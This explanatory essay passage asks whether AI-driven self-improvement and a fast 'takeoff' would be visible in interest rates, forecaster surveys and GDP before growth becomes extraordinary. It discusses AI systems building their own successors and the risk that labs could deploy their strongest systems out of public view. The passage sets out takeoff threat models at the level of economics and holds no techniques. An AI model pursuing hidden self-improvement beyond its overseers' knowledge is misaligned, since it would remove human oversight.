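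*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) approaches the same question with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of systems. The number can pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up, just as an epidemic can be growing when there are only a few cases. Progress can also be very fast while the number is below 1, if companies keep adding chips and staff. Rapid improvement alone therefore does not show that AI is driving its own progress.

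Even a real acceleration might be brief. Suppose training depends on two kinds of algorithm and AI can improve only one of them. Once that one uses almost no computing, the other accounts for nearly all the computing that training needs, and improving the first any further barely reduces the total. Some software is also close to its limit, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

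Cunningham and his co-authors distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise output. AI might become very good at problems with answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code optimisation, without getting much better at running a hospital. They think narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. In that case, the research loop could pass its threshold while GDP kept growing at its usual rate, at least until the gains spread to other kinds of work.

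### What investors and forecasters expect

Long-term interest rates offer an indirect measure of what people with money at stake expect. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. A standard formula, which goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928, is

real interest rate = impatience + θ × growth of consumption per person

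where θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1% and θ at 1, consumption growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. If investors were certain that growth would be 2% for twenty years and then 30% for ten, the thirty-year rate would be about 12%. A rise of that size would be impossible to miss.

Interest rates would rise much less if investors were unsure that this boom would happen. If they gave it a one-in-ten chance, the thirty-year rate would rise only from 3% to about 3.3%, and at even odds it would rise to about 5.1%. The effect is small because bond prices depend mostly on the futures in which people would still need the money. Ordinary interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth within thirty years, but we can't tell from them whether investors think the chance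 is 1% or 10%.

Bond yields were rising in 2026, and an IMF official listed them among the risks to the economy. But inflation was also rising and governments were borrowing heavily, and both push yields up regardless of AI.

Surveyed forecasters also think a sudden change is unlikely. In August 2025, METR published forecasts of whether growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) gave it 8%. Some people in the AI industry expect faster change. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

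These forecasts are about different events, so they don't directly contradict each other. If chips were the bottleneck, an AI could build its successor without effective compute growing three times as fast. Neither event would necessarily affect output by 2029. The IMF's economists and the executives in Yotzov's survey were forecasting only the next year or the next three years, so their forecasts don't show what they think about a later explosion.

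### Whether GDP would register the change in time

A four-year doubling of economic output can only be confirmed once the four years are over. In a comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one participant rescales the industrial revolution to a modern pace. In this scenario, American output doubles in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then doubles again in 7. A cautious observer would begin to suspect a new growth mode only at the end of the second doubling, when it might be too late to change its course.

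Statistics could reveal a new acceleration well before the economy had doubled. An economy that doubles in 7 years grows by about 10% a year, and two or three such years in the United States would be widely noticed. Smaller changes are harder to detect. In November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimate of second-quarter productivity growth from 1.4% to 2.1%, a change as large as the whole improvement in productivity growth since 2019.

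On the path in the revenue table, AI would add 0.6 percentage points to world growth in 2028, 1.9 in 2029 and 5.7 in 2030. A war or a recession could hide the 2028 effect, so GDP would give a clear signal about a year before growth became extraordinary. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a similarly short interval in Tom Davidson's model of AI progress, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. It becomes far more capable than people within another year. Official statisticians would publish only a few annual figures in that time.

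*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* makes the more basic objection that GDP should not define when transformative AI arrives or how fast it takes off, because the most important events could happen before output rises. For example, a company could keep its best systems for its own research, or a government could use them for weapons. Neither would add much to GDP at first, but both could matter more than a few percentage points of growth.

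This is a good reason not to rely on GDP for early warning. But a third great acceleration would be an acceleration in output, so only output data such as GDP can finally show whether AI has brought one. Earlier signs would have to come from AI developers. Cunningham and his co-authors ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Outsiders have almost no data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research.
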